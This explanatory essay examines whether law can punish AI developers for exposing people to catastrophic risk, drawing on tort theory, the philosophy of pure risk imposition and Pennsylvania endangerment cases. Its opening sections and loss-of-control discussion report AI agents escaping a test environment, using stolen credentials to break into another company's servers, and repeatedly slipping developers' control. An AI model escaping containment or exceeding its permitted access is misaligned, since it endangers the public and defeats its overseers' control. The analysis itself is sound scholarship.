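# Sanctions for exposing others to catastrophic AI risk

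## What a risk-based sanction is

A risk-based sanction is a lawful penalty that depends on risk rather than injury, so it can apply even if nobody is harmed. A court or regulator may impose it because someone endangered other people, or the penalty may itself be a danger to the offender. Philosophers and criminal lawyers have argued over the idea for decades. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI) because some legal scholars think an AI disaster could be too large for any lawsuit to deal with afterwards.

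Suppose two AI companies, Alder and Birch, each test how well their new model can hack by asking it to write a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A secure enclosure for the test would take another two months to build, so each company uses one that its own engineers have called leaky. At Alder the worm gets out, hospitals and power companies in a dozen countries lose their systems, and thousands of people die. Birch is no more careful than Alder, and its worm also gets out, but it crashes on the first outside machine it reaches.

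The pair is a corporate version of one from the philosopher David Lewis's *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy, equally intent on killing. Dee hits and Dum misses, so the law treats Dee as a murderer but gives Dum only a short prison sentence. Lewis looked for a justification for this difference and thought there was probably no adequate one.

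If penalties come only after harm, the law can't adequately penalize either Birch or Alder. A claim for damages needs an injury, and Birch didn't cause one. Alder has injured so many people that everything it owns would cover only a small fraction of the claims, and in a worse case no court would survive to hear them. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), allows for a harm so disruptive that the legal system stops working.

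Birch has a rough real-life counterpart. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to the Associated Press, in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's Office, in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accused OpenAI of having "endangered the public" by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Much of the state's complaint concerns what could happen to critical infrastructure and the public, though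 the case also involves actual harm, since the agents broke into a real company.

### A penalty because of a risk, and a penalty that is a risk

The phrase "risk-based sanction" covers two different things. One is a risk-triggered sanction, which penalises someone for creating a risk, even if no harm follows. For example, a court may take away a drunk driver's licence because she might have hit somebody, although she did not. A harm-triggered sanction, by contrast, is a penalty or damages award that falls due only once somebody has suffered harm.

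A risk-based sanction can also be a penalty that is itself a gamble, and prison is the everyday example. Where inmates live with what Lewis calls "capricious violence", a prison sentence is partly a sentence to run a risk. If two burglars get two years each, one may come home unhurt and the other with a fractured skull. Lewis calls a punishment that works this way a penal lottery.

A penalty can impose a risk, punish someone for creating a risk, or do both. The burglars face a risk as punishment for a completed theft. The drunk driver created only a chance of harm, but she is certain to lose her licence. Lewis also imagined a punishment that does both, in which anyone who exposes a victim to a risk of death faces a like risk of death. California's claim against OpenAI resembles the drunk driver's case in that the state wants definite sums of money and definite orders, partly in response to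 a danger.

A sanction is a form of punishment, so some of the unpleasant things a government does to a dangerous company don't count as sanctions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 16*, the notes for a philosophy class on Lewis's paper, lists three marks of punishment: it harms the person, it responds to an offence, and it falls on the actual or supposed offender. Forced quarantine isn't punishment, because the patient has committed no offence, and an order to close a leaky test facility seems similar to quarantine. California's suit against OpenAI seeks a mixture of remedies. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants injunctions (orders to change conduct), disgorgement (giving up profits from the misconduct), and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. Only the civil penalties are plainly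 punitive. A sanction also has to come from a lawful authority through a fair procedure, so a boycott of OpenAI would not count, however much it cost the company.

### Tort, criminal law and regulation

Tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them, already covers AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to the people their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract or special statute. In one of the paper's examples, a worm escapes from a careless developer's test and damages millions of machines. The victims could sue, but they would have to trace a chain of causes from the developer's decision to their loss.

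In criminal law the state prosecutes, and a conviction carries condemnation as well as prison or a fine. Prosecutors usually have to prove something about the defendant's state of mind, but they don't always have to prove an injury. Drunk driving, for example, is an endangerment offence, which means the crime is complete once the danger exists.

In regulation, a legislature or agency sets rules before anything has gone wrong, perhaps requiring a licence, and fines companies that break them, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A risk-triggered sanction therefore fits most easily into regulation, less easily into criminal law, and least easily into ordinary tort. These categories overlap, though. When a company breaks a safety statute and somebody gets hurt, courts often treat the breach as strong evidence of carelessness in the tort case. California's suit doesn't fit neatly into any of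 the categories, because it is a civil action in which a public official asks for penalties.

Ordinary tort law does not reach Birch because its normal remedy is compensation, which courts measure by the victim's loss. If there is no loss, the court awards nothing. Punishment is instead measured by the gravity of what the offender did, which can be considerable even when no one has suffered a loss. Tort law does allow punitive damages, which a court adds to compensation to punish and deter, but these ordinarily still require a victim with a claim.

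Liability also varies in how much blame it requires. Under the ordinary standard, negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Recklessness is more serious and means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Alder looks reckless because its own engineers had warned it. Liability depends heavily on what a company could have foreseen. California alleges that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable", and OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The attorney general also pointed to nearly a decade of warnings by the company about AI-powered cyberattacks (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Van der Merwe and colleagues had already written in 2024 that companies' acknowledgements of possible misuse would help to show that the misuse was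 foreseeable.

Strict liability applies regardless of blame. Someone who keeps a tiger or stores explosives in a town must pay for any damage that results, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Courts reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but note that judges are slow to add new activities to this category.

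They also worry that strict liability would discourage useful innovation, because a developer would pay for all the harm it did while capturing only part of the good. Weil replies that governments should subsidize the uncaptured benefits, and that excusing companies from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy. He adds that strict liability is easier to administer, which seems right, since no jury has to decide what reasonable care means in a field with few settled practices. Whether strict liability would discourage innovation depends on whether governments would pay the subsidies.

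Strict liability removes the need to prove fault but, unlike a risk-triggered sanction, still requires harm. A third company whose worm escaped from an excellent enclosure and did damage would be strictly liable, but Birch would not be, because it caused no harm.

### Expected harm

If the size of the actual damage can't set Birch's penalty, something else has to, and the usual candidate is expected harm: the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Weil gives an example, with figures chosen for illustration. A company deploys a system that has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage on average. Then

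0.002 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $2,000,000,000.

If Alder's and Birch's tests each had a 1-in-500 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm from each was $2 billion, even though one company caused that damage and the other caused none. A company that takes this gamble will cause no damage in 499 cases out of 500. In theory, the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment in the remaining case would give it the right incentive, but only if it could pay. Lawyers call a company that can't pay "judgment-proof".

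The California penalties look small beside such a sum. According to IBTimes UK, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told officials it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, penalties of $2,500 per violation would total $400,000. A court might instead count violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI's safety statements misled, and the injunctions and disgorgement could cost far more. No court has yet ruled on any of this. Still, a fine per violation does not inherently depend on how much harm could have occurred.

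Expected harm is also a crude measure. A 0.2% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster has the same expected harm as a certain loss of $2 billion, but many people would prefer the certain loss, particularly if the disaster would cause mass death.

### What counts as a catastrophic AI risk

A catastrophic AI risk is a chance that an AI system will cause, or help someone cause, death or destruction on a scale that a society could not easily absorb. For example, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, a policy that the AI company Anthropic adopted in 2023 referred to thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Statutes set their own thresholds.

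The danger people raise most readily is the misuse of AI to make weapons that kill in large numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, in The Straits Times, describes a September report by Anthropic on people who had used its model in attempts to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The article also cites a 2025 finding by the research organisation RAND that turning such knowledge into a working weapon still takes expert laboratory skill. That finding is somewhat reassuring, but models have improved a great deal since.

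The next risk is large cyberattacks. The same newspaper article describes an attacker who used commercial AI models against nine Mexican government agencies and compromised about 400 million records. The theft was enormous but nowhere near a catastrophe in the sense above. The worry is that someone could use the same skill against hospitals or a power grid.

Loss of control is a further risk, and it can arise without a human attacker. In February 2026, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, sounded more concerned. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) found that the OpenAI incident in July had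 combined the conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The two judgements are closer than they look, because people stopped the incident, so it fell short of the February definition. The panel also does not predict a severe loss of control, though it does not find that uncertainty reassuring.

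Nobody can say precisely how likely an AI catastrophe is. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* quotes researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute on a "broad consensus regarding the realistic possibility of catastrophic AI risk". That is a reason to worry, but a court can't calculate a sanction from it without a numerical probability.

Sanctions could fall on developers or operators. Bengio and colleagues define a developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems. Frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models, matter most here. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and laws usually identify such developers by how much computing power they use in training. An operator runs or deploys a system that someone else built, as a bank does when it lets a bought-in agent handle payments.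 At Alder, at Birch and at OpenAI in July, the developer was running its own system, so only one company could be blamed, but often there will be two. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. Both contributed to the danger, so a penalty for creating risk has to divide responsibility between them.

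### Four questions about Birch

Lewis suggests in a footnote that Dee violates his victim's right not to be harmed and right not to be endangered, while Dum violates only the second. If people do have a right not to be endangered, Birch may have wronged millions of people who will never hear about the test. Otherwise, a penalty needs another justification, such as its effect on other companies.

Even if Birch wronged people, it may not be punishable. Drunk driving is a clearly defined crime that every driver knows about. Birch ran a test with few precedents, through dozens of employees, some of whom sincerely thought it would be safe. Prosecutors would need an offence that covers the test, and they would have to attribute the required state of mind to somebody.

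It is also uncertain whether punishment would deter companies. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the effect of threatened liability depends on a company's own estimate of the danger, so the company with the most irrational confidence in its model is the least deterred and the most likely to go ahead. They also fear that companies will avoid investigating risks if the records could later help prove negligence. Penalizing near misses, which are incidents that could easily have become catastrophes, makes that concern more serious. OpenAI announced the July hack itself, and the count of more than 80 lost-control incidents in the state's complaint came from the company. After reading the news, Birch's managers might decide not to disclose the worm.

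Last, somebody has to measure the risk. Weil concedes that this is a "formidable epistemic challenge", but he argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on estimating it, and that a jury looking at a system that has already failed knows more than a regulator guessing beforehand. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but courts would still need a way to estimate the risk. They can use blood tests and decades of crash records to do this for drunk drivers. In Birch's case, they would have only one escaped worm and the opinions of experts, many of whom work for Birch's competitors.

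## Whether exposing people to risk wrongs them when no harm follows

Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, uses a case of secret Russian roulette to isolate what he calls pure risk imposition. A woman is asleep when her housemate points a revolver with one loaded chamber at her and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and the housemate never does it again or mentions it. If the sleeper had found out, she might have become frightened, bought a lock or moved house, and those would be ordinary harms. As it is, she wakes up no worse off than if her housemate had left her alone.

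Almost everyone thinks the housemate acted wrongly. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, argues that whoever plays this game also violates the sleeper's rights. No amount of fun could justify it, a bystander could have used force to stop it, and the state could legitimately punish the player, perhaps severely. If that is right, it is fair in at least one case to punish someone for imposing a risk that caused no harm. But it isn't obvious why it is fair, or whether the same reason would justify punishing Birch, the AI company whose escaped worm crashed before it did any damage.

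The easiest explanation would be that risk is itself a harm. John Stuart Mill thought society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and a government that accepts his principle could justify punishing Birch much more easily if endangering people already harmed them.

### Whether risk is itself a harm

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003) that being put at risk is itself a harm. In Bowen's reconstruction, her premise is that people are worse off when they don't get what they want, and people generally want not to be at risk. So anyone who puts them at risk makes them worse off, even if no injury follows and they never hear about it.

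Stephen Perry, who denies that risk is a harm, objects that people can prefer almost anything, including a risky situation to a safe one. Bowen doesn't think this is much of a problem, because anyone who thinks a person's good depends on her desires already accepts that different things are good for different people. A harder problem is that people often want what is bad for them, as when someone wants a slice of cherry pie because she doesn't know she has become allergic to cherries. We might count only the desires people would have if they knew all the facts, but a sleeper who knew all the facts would know that the gun wasn't going to fire, so she would have nothing to object to. Bowen answers that she could know everything about the gun beforehand without knowing how the game would end.

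His own objection is stronger. People want some things only as a means to others. A skier hopes for snow in the mountains, the snow falls, and then he doesn't go skiing, so the snow did him no good. Similarly, the sleeper seems to want not to be at risk only because she doesn't want to be shot, and she wasn't. A few people may hate risk for its own sake, but then the game would harm them and not sleepers who don't, although it surely wrongs both. Zhou still defends the desire-based view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

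John Oberdiek, in "The Moral Significance of Risking" (2012), agrees that pure risk does no material harm but thinks it wrongs people by taking away safe options. People need an adequate range of worthwhile options to run their own lives. Someone who hides a trap on a path removes the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever does. Oberdiek argues that risk in general removes options in the same way, so it sets back a person's interest in autonomy whether or not she notices. Bowen and Maheshwari (2021), in "On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm", count this as a version of the view that risk is itself a harm, since losing autonomy may make a person's life go worse.

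The account explains what is wrong with trapping people better than it explains what is wrong with risking shooting them. The sleeper wasn't choosing anything, so it is hard to name an option that her housemate took away. A baby has no autonomy to lose, yet playing Russian roulette on a baby is no better. The legal scholar Anthony Sebok, writing in the online review journal Jotwell, imagines someone secretly firing a revolver at a diner with no bullet in the chamber. Any options the diner lost returned an instant later. Another commentator in Jotwell compares a gun that will kill you only if you stay in your chair with a contraption that will kill you only if you leave it. The contraption closes off nearly everything you could do, but if you were planning to sit there for a while, the gun is clearly worse.

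So Perry seems right that pure risk usually isn't a harm. It may still be a wrong, because the housemate may have had no right to risk someone else's life. But it is hard to work out how far a right against risk extends.

### Unreal, unknown and widely spread risks

If the housemate's one bullet was a dud, the sleeper was never in danger, but the housemate behaved just as badly. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, is a historical example. Physicists on the project had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and they thought it very unlikely. Häggström (2025) recounts in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that they described further work as "highly desirable" in their report. The people who went ahead with the test did not know, as we now do, that the atmosphere could not have ignited.

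Oberdiek handles such cases by judging risk on the evidence a reasonable person would have, according to a Jotwell review of his later book. By that standard, the dud and the nuclear test can both count as risky. The verdict seems right, but it fits poorly with his explanation, because a trap that isn't there doesn't block anyone's path. For penalties, the evidence has to matter more than the hidden facts. If an expert later showed that Birch's worm could never have spread, Birch's managers would still have gambled, even though they got lucky.

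A factory releases a vapour that raises everyone's chance of cancer, at a time when no scientist could have known this. The factory imposed a risk if risk means how often people in that position fall ill, but not if it means what a reasonable person would have believed. Judith Thomson, whose essay "Imposing Risks" appeared in a 1986 collection, described turning on her stove and accidentally causing a neighbour's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. Some philosophers think those claims contradict each other. Still, it would be unjust to punish Thomson or the factory. *Risk, Death and Harm* (Adler 2003) argues that imposing risk in the first, statistical sense should be neither a tort nor a crime, at least if torts and crimes require harm.

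However, a company can't avoid blame by refusing to investigate. Oberdiek includes a duty to take reasonable care to find out the facts before acting. If Birch's engineers had never inspected the enclosure, that would itself breach this duty.

Very small risks to very many people are harder to assess. Smith takes a case from the philosopher David McCarthy in which a man has to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, he gives his one neighbour a 1-in-1,000 chance of injury. If he dumps it in a river, he gives each of a million people downstream a 1-in-a-million chance. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one person gets hurt is nearly two in three, so dumping it in the river is worse. But if people have a right only against risks above some threshold, say 1 in 500,000, then only dumping it in the pond violates a right.

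The victims of an AI catastrophe would probably all suffer together, which complicates the question. Suppose one activity gives each of eight billion people an independent one-in-a-billion chance of dying. It will kill about eight people on average and is practically certain to kill somebody. Another activity has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone at once. The average is again eight deaths and each person's risk is the same, but almost certainly nobody dies. A theory based on each person's risk taken separately can't distinguish the two activities.

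By the same arithmetic, Birch's gamble poses only a tiny risk to any one person. Suppose the test had a 1-in-500 chance of causing a disaster that would kill a million people, drawn at random from the world's population. Each person then ran a risk of 1 in 4 million, well below Smith's illustrative threshold, even though the expected number of deaths was 2,000.

### The paralysis problem

If there were no threshold and people had a right against every risk, however small, almost every action would violate somebody's rights. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem. Making toast, for example, slightly raises the chance of a fire that kills a neighbour. Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* gives the example of planes flying overhead. An airline can't get permission from everyone under the flight path, and if it needed to, a single refusal would ground the plane. Driving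 would be impermissible too.

A risk threshold would solve this problem, but it has the trouble with the river and would also permit too much. Smith imagines a player who picks at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, and fires at a sleeper. The chance of death is 1 in 600,000, yet it still seems wrong for him to fire, and it seems that the state may punish him if he does.

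McCarthy accepts that every risk imposed on others infringes a right but says that good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. For example, you may take a stranger's medicine without asking if you suddenly fall ill and will die without it. Smith replies that people rarely have such weighty reasons for making toast, which also puts others at some risk, and that a right isn't worth much if a wish for toast can override it.

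Smith's own solution depends on how much explanation a death would need. If someone played roulette with any number of revolvers and killed the sleeper, nobody would wonder how it could have happened. If a toaster killed the neighbour, people would want to know about the wiring, the gas supply and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could kill them without any such unusual explanation. This distinguishes playing roulette from making toast, and it gives everyone along the river a complaint. It also seems to count against Birch, since a worm's escape from an enclosure that engineers have called leaky needs no special explanation. It is harder to say whether the blackouts and deaths that might follow would need one. Smith also admits that the answer can depend on how the act is described, and Birch's lawyers would presumably describe it as routine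 software testing.

Robert Nozick faced the same difficulty in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974). He noted that mining and trains may endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette does, if the gun has enough chambers. A society might ban the game but allow mines and trains because they are valuable. That policy is sensible, but somebody has to decide what counts as valuable, and Nozick doubted that anyone could use a theory of natural rights to draw the line exactly.

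Nozick considered three policies for a risky act. A society can ban it and punish it even when nobody gets hurt, allow it if the risk-taker compensates the people he injures, or allow it if he pays everyone he exposes. Paying everyone comes closest to buying their consent, but the transaction costs would be enormous. Compensating only the injured is more practical, though it fails when the victims are dead or the risk-taker can't pay. Nozick asked how anyone can be free to impose risks that he could never pay for. He also worried that banning all such risks would leave people with little freedom, since a driver with epilepsy, for example, might never have an accident.

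His compromise was that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety must compensate anyone whom the ban seriously disadvantages. The driver with epilepsy should get help with the cost of taxis. The roulette player should get nothing, and the same goes for a manufacturer who can't use an unusually dangerous process but has other ways to make a living. Frontier AI development is far more like the manufacturing process than like driving, because hardly anyone does it and the companies that do could sell something less dangerous.

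Another answer to the paralysis problem is that the risks are mutual. Charles Fried, as Nozick reports, suggested that people would agree to let each other impose the normal risks of life because each gains the same freedom in return. Nozick objected that a child who dies in a road accident never got to use her share of the freedom. The legal scholar George Fletcher built a theory of tort around a related idea in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory" (1972). On his theory, drivers endanger one another about equally, so a careful driver who has an accident owes nothing. But a pilot whose plane falls on a house has imposed a risk on the owner that the owner never imposed on him, so he should pay even if he was careful.

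Fletcher was explaining who should pay compensation, so his theory doesn't by itself justify punishing anyone. It does help explain why Birch's conduct is unfair. Alder and Birch may endanger each other about equally, but Birch also endangers people like a nurse in Nairobi, who poses no comparable risk in return.

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. They disagree about whether to assess people's complaints before or after the outcome of a risk is known. Suppose a disease will leave each of a million children with a permanent limp. A treatment would prevent the limp but kill ten of them, and no one can tell which ten. Before the treatment, it may be a good bet for every child. Afterwards, the ten who died have a much stronger complaint than anyone with a limp could have had. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*,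 favours judging by each person's prospects beforehand, which would allow the treatment and most driving and flying.

Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* explains that both tests have awkward results. If we judge by prospects beforehand, the treatment becomes objectionable once a doctor learns the ten children's names, even though ten die either way. If we judge by the outcome, we may have to forbid ordinary practices that will eventually kill someone. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms that happen and the risks people have to live under. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that judging beforehand can't explain why the eventual victims should get any compensation, which seems to me a serious gap in a theory meant to justify dangerous but useful activities.

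### Risking everyone without asking

The mathematician Häggström applies these questions to AI with a thought experiment about a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge begins to lift. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. In Altman's case, the chance of disaster was unknown, far more lives were at stake, and he did not ask the people at risk.

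Häggström thinks all of these differences call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. He treats the benefits a little too briefly, since a useful product for many millions of people is worth much more than five minutes. But the taxi example does show that sharing the danger doesn't replace consent. The driver would die in the crash too, and his passengers can still refuse. An AI developer who would die along with everyone else has shown that he is sincere, and perhaps that he will be careful, but that doesn't give him the right to decide for other people.

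Getting consent from eight billion people individually isn't feasible. Häggström accepts that no large engineering project could go ahead if everyone had a veto, and that anything less isn't informed consent in the medical sense. He asks instead for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. A majority vote would still leave some people exposed against their will, as it does when a country builds a nuclear power station, but the company taking the risk wouldn't be the one approving it.

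The best case for going ahead without consent is that AI could make everyone safer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Häggström quotes, calls the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. He reasons that plenty of other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. To see how this could work, suppose humanity has a 10% chance of destroying itself without advanced AI, and that AI, if it doesn't kill us, would cut that to 7.5%. With a 2% risk from the AI itself, the total is

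0.02 + (0.98 × 0.075) = 0.0935,

or about 9.4%, which is lower than 10%. Everyone's chance of survival has gone up. On Frick's test, it would be hard for anyone to complain, and the developer would look rather like a surgeon who operates on an unconscious patient because waiting for consent would be worse for her. Nozick, too, thought that the great benefits of an act could sometimes justify doing it without consent when consent was impossible or very costly to get, provided that compensation followed.

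This is a good argument if the numbers are right. With a 10% risk from AI, the same calculation gives a total of nearly 17%, and the gamble makes everyone less safe. Häggström puts the current risk well into double digits, and he cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated it at 10 to 25%. Häggström adds that a 2% allowance can't start over with each new model. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Nobody could compensate the victims of extinction, so Nozick's condition could not be met in that case.

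People also differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Someone dying of cancer might gladly accept a 2% risk of extinction for a decent chance of a cure, while a healthy ten-year-old has much more to lose. And unlike an unconscious patient on an operating table, people can vote. Häggström cites polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow AI development.

Häggström considers several reasons why developers carry on although they know the danger. They may think that somebody else will build the technology anyway, that it is better for humanity if their own company gets there first, or that they can solve the safety problems in time. They also have ordinary commercial incentives. The first two reasons could have some merit, because a careful company that displaces a reckless one may reduce the total risk. But every company can tell itself this. Häggström describes how OpenAI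 grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI out of distrust of OpenAI, so each new founder's attempt to make the race safer added another competitor.

Even if Aaronson is right about AI in general, his argument doesn't help Birch. The cures and protections that might justify building advanced AI didn't depend on testing a worm in a leaky enclosure. Birch could have had all of them by waiting for a secure enclosure, so it gained only two months by endangering everyone.

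## Crimes of endangerment and whether they reach AI developers

Criminal law already punishes people for creating certain dangers, even if nobody gets hurt. The broadest American offence of this kind is reckless endangerment. It comes from section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have borrowed from. Pennsylvania's version, in the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*, makes it a misdemeanour to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury". New York also has a felony version, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reckless endangerment in the first degree*, for people who create a grave risk of death with depraved indifference to human life.

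Section 220.2 of the Code adds an offence for larger dangers, called risking a catastrophe. Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in FindLaw's *Causing or risking catastrophe*, covers anyone who recklessly creates a risk of catastrophe "in the employment of fire, explosives or other dangerous ...". The other means include floods, collapsing buildings, poison gas, radioactive material and "any other means of causing potentially widespread injury or damage". Pennsylvania's courts take "catastrophe" to mean widespread injury or damage, a much lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

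Both offences require recklessness, the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Code also requires that disregarding the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation (quoted in Paul Robinson, *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, 2003). Someone who should have noticed the risk but didn't is only negligent, and neither offence covers negligence.

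The Code's drafters believed that luck shouldn't affect punishment, because a gunman who misses is as dangerous as one who hits. But they made it a felony to cause a catastrophe recklessly and only a misdemeanour to risk one. Robinson suspects they expected the public to find equal penalties absurd. Pennsylvania raised both grades but kept the difference between them, so Alder would face a second-degree felony charge there and Birch a third-degree one. Lewis found the same sort of difference hard to justify in the case of Dee and Dum.

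Prosecutors couldn't charge Birch with attempting to kill anyone. In *Criminalizing Endangerment*, the philosopher Antony Duff distinguishes attacks from endangerments. An attacker intends harm, so if the victim escapes, the attack has failed. Someone who only endangers others may be relieved when nothing happens, as Birch's managers no doubt were when the worm crashed. Duff thinks an attacker shows hostility to the victim, while a person who culpably endangers others shows indifference to them.

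English and American law both have a general offence of attempt for failed attacks, but neither has an equally general offence for creating dangers that cause no harm. Section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code comes closest, since it covers any method of endangering someone's life or body. English law punishes only particular methods, so an English prosecutor would first have to find an offence that fits a poorly contained software test. English law may take this approach partly because ordinary life is full of risks and somebody has to decide which are acceptable. Parliament can decide this for one activity at a time, whereas the Model Penal Code leaves much of the decision to juries.

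Neither system has a general offence of endangering property, although both make it a crime to endanger it with fire or explosives. If Birch's worm had threatened only bank records, reckless endangerment wouldn't apply.

### How Pennsylvania has used the offence

In *Commonwealth v. Scatena* (Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, 1985), the defendants were a father and two sons who ran a garage in Pittston. From August 1978 to July 1979 they charged $150, and later $200, a truckload to pour industrial waste down a borehole into an abandoned mine. They dumped hundreds of thousands of gallons, including at least 66,000 gallons of waste cyanide. At the end of July the waste escaped into the Susquehanna River, which supplies water to Danville. Within two days an oil sheen covered the river from bank to bank for 35 miles. State officials contained most of the spill, and prosecutors never proved that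 it had injured anyone.

The court upheld the convictions for risking a catastrophe by four votes to three. The majority thought it irrelevant that the state's quick response had averted a disaster. It also rejected the argument that prosecutors needed an expert to testify exactly how toxic the waste was. It reasoned that no expert has to explain that a driver risked a catastrophe when he deliberately took a bus full of schoolchildren through a red light at high speed, even if they all survived.

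Justice Flaherty, dissenting, thought the Scatenas had behaved outrageously but that the prosecution hadn't shown the waste could have caused widespread injury. He argued that dropping a lit match on a bare marble floor is careless, but risks a catastrophe only if something nearby can burn. Danville's waterworks might have filtered out nearly all the waste, and the trial record contained no evidence of even one dead fish. His demand for proof that widespread injury was possible seems reasonable, because without it a jury could convict someone of risking a catastrophe that was physically impossible.

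The sentences for risking a catastrophe were light. Elmo Scatena, the father, received probation and a $5,000 fine for that crime, compared with 11 to 22 months in prison and $195,000 in fines for breaking water-pollution rules.

Twenty years later, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania applied the offence in *Commonwealth v. Karetny* (2005) to two men who ran a nightclub on a decaying pier in Philadelphia. Engineers had been warning them about the pier since 1995. Because of the cost, the men refused to rebuild it and stopped monitoring it. On the morning of 18 May 2000, an experienced marine builder told them that it would probably collapse between eight and nine that evening. Employees covered the cracks with steel plates, a rug and flowerpots, and the club opened. The pier fell into the river at about eight, killing three women and injuring 43 other people.

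Two lower courts had thrown out the charge of risking a catastrophe. They reasoned that the men had merely failed to stop the pier from collapsing, and hadn't "employed" it as an arsonist employs fire. The supreme court disagreed. The men had advertised the club, kept it open and hidden the cracks, and a jury could find that this amounted to employing a dangerous means. The court also held that a means doesn't have to be dangerous in itself, as long as it has the potential to cause a catastrophe.

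That decision only allowed the case to go to trial. Eli Karetny was never convicted of the charge, because prosecutors withdrew it in 2007 when he pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and reckless endangerment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pier 34 owner, operator enter pleas, avoid retrial in collapse* (2007).

The Scatenas had polluted a river, and three people had died in the pier case. Prosecutors were less successful in a case closer to pure risk. Midpage's *Commonwealth v. McCoy* summarises a 2018 appeal about a marijuana-growing operation. An expert had called the operation's heat lamp and wiring an "extreme fire hazard", but the defence argued that the evidence showed at most a danger of a local fire. Pennsylvania's Superior Court, which sits below the state's supreme court, reversed McCoy's convictions for both risking a catastrophe and reckless endangerment.

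### Whether a prosecutor could convict Birch

Birch's worm probably counts as a dangerous means. Since *Karetny*, such a means doesn't have to resemble an avalanche or poison gas, and a program that copies itself into hospitals and power companies could plainly cause widespread damage. Birch also employed its worm in a more obvious sense than the nightclub's managers employed their pier, because its engineers asked for the worm and then ran it.

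A company that merely left a dangerous model on a badly protected server would have a better defence. Pennsylvania has a lesser offence, failure to prevent a catastrophe, for people who knew they had a legal duty to act or who created the danger themselves. It might cover Birch if the managers noticed the escape and warned no one.

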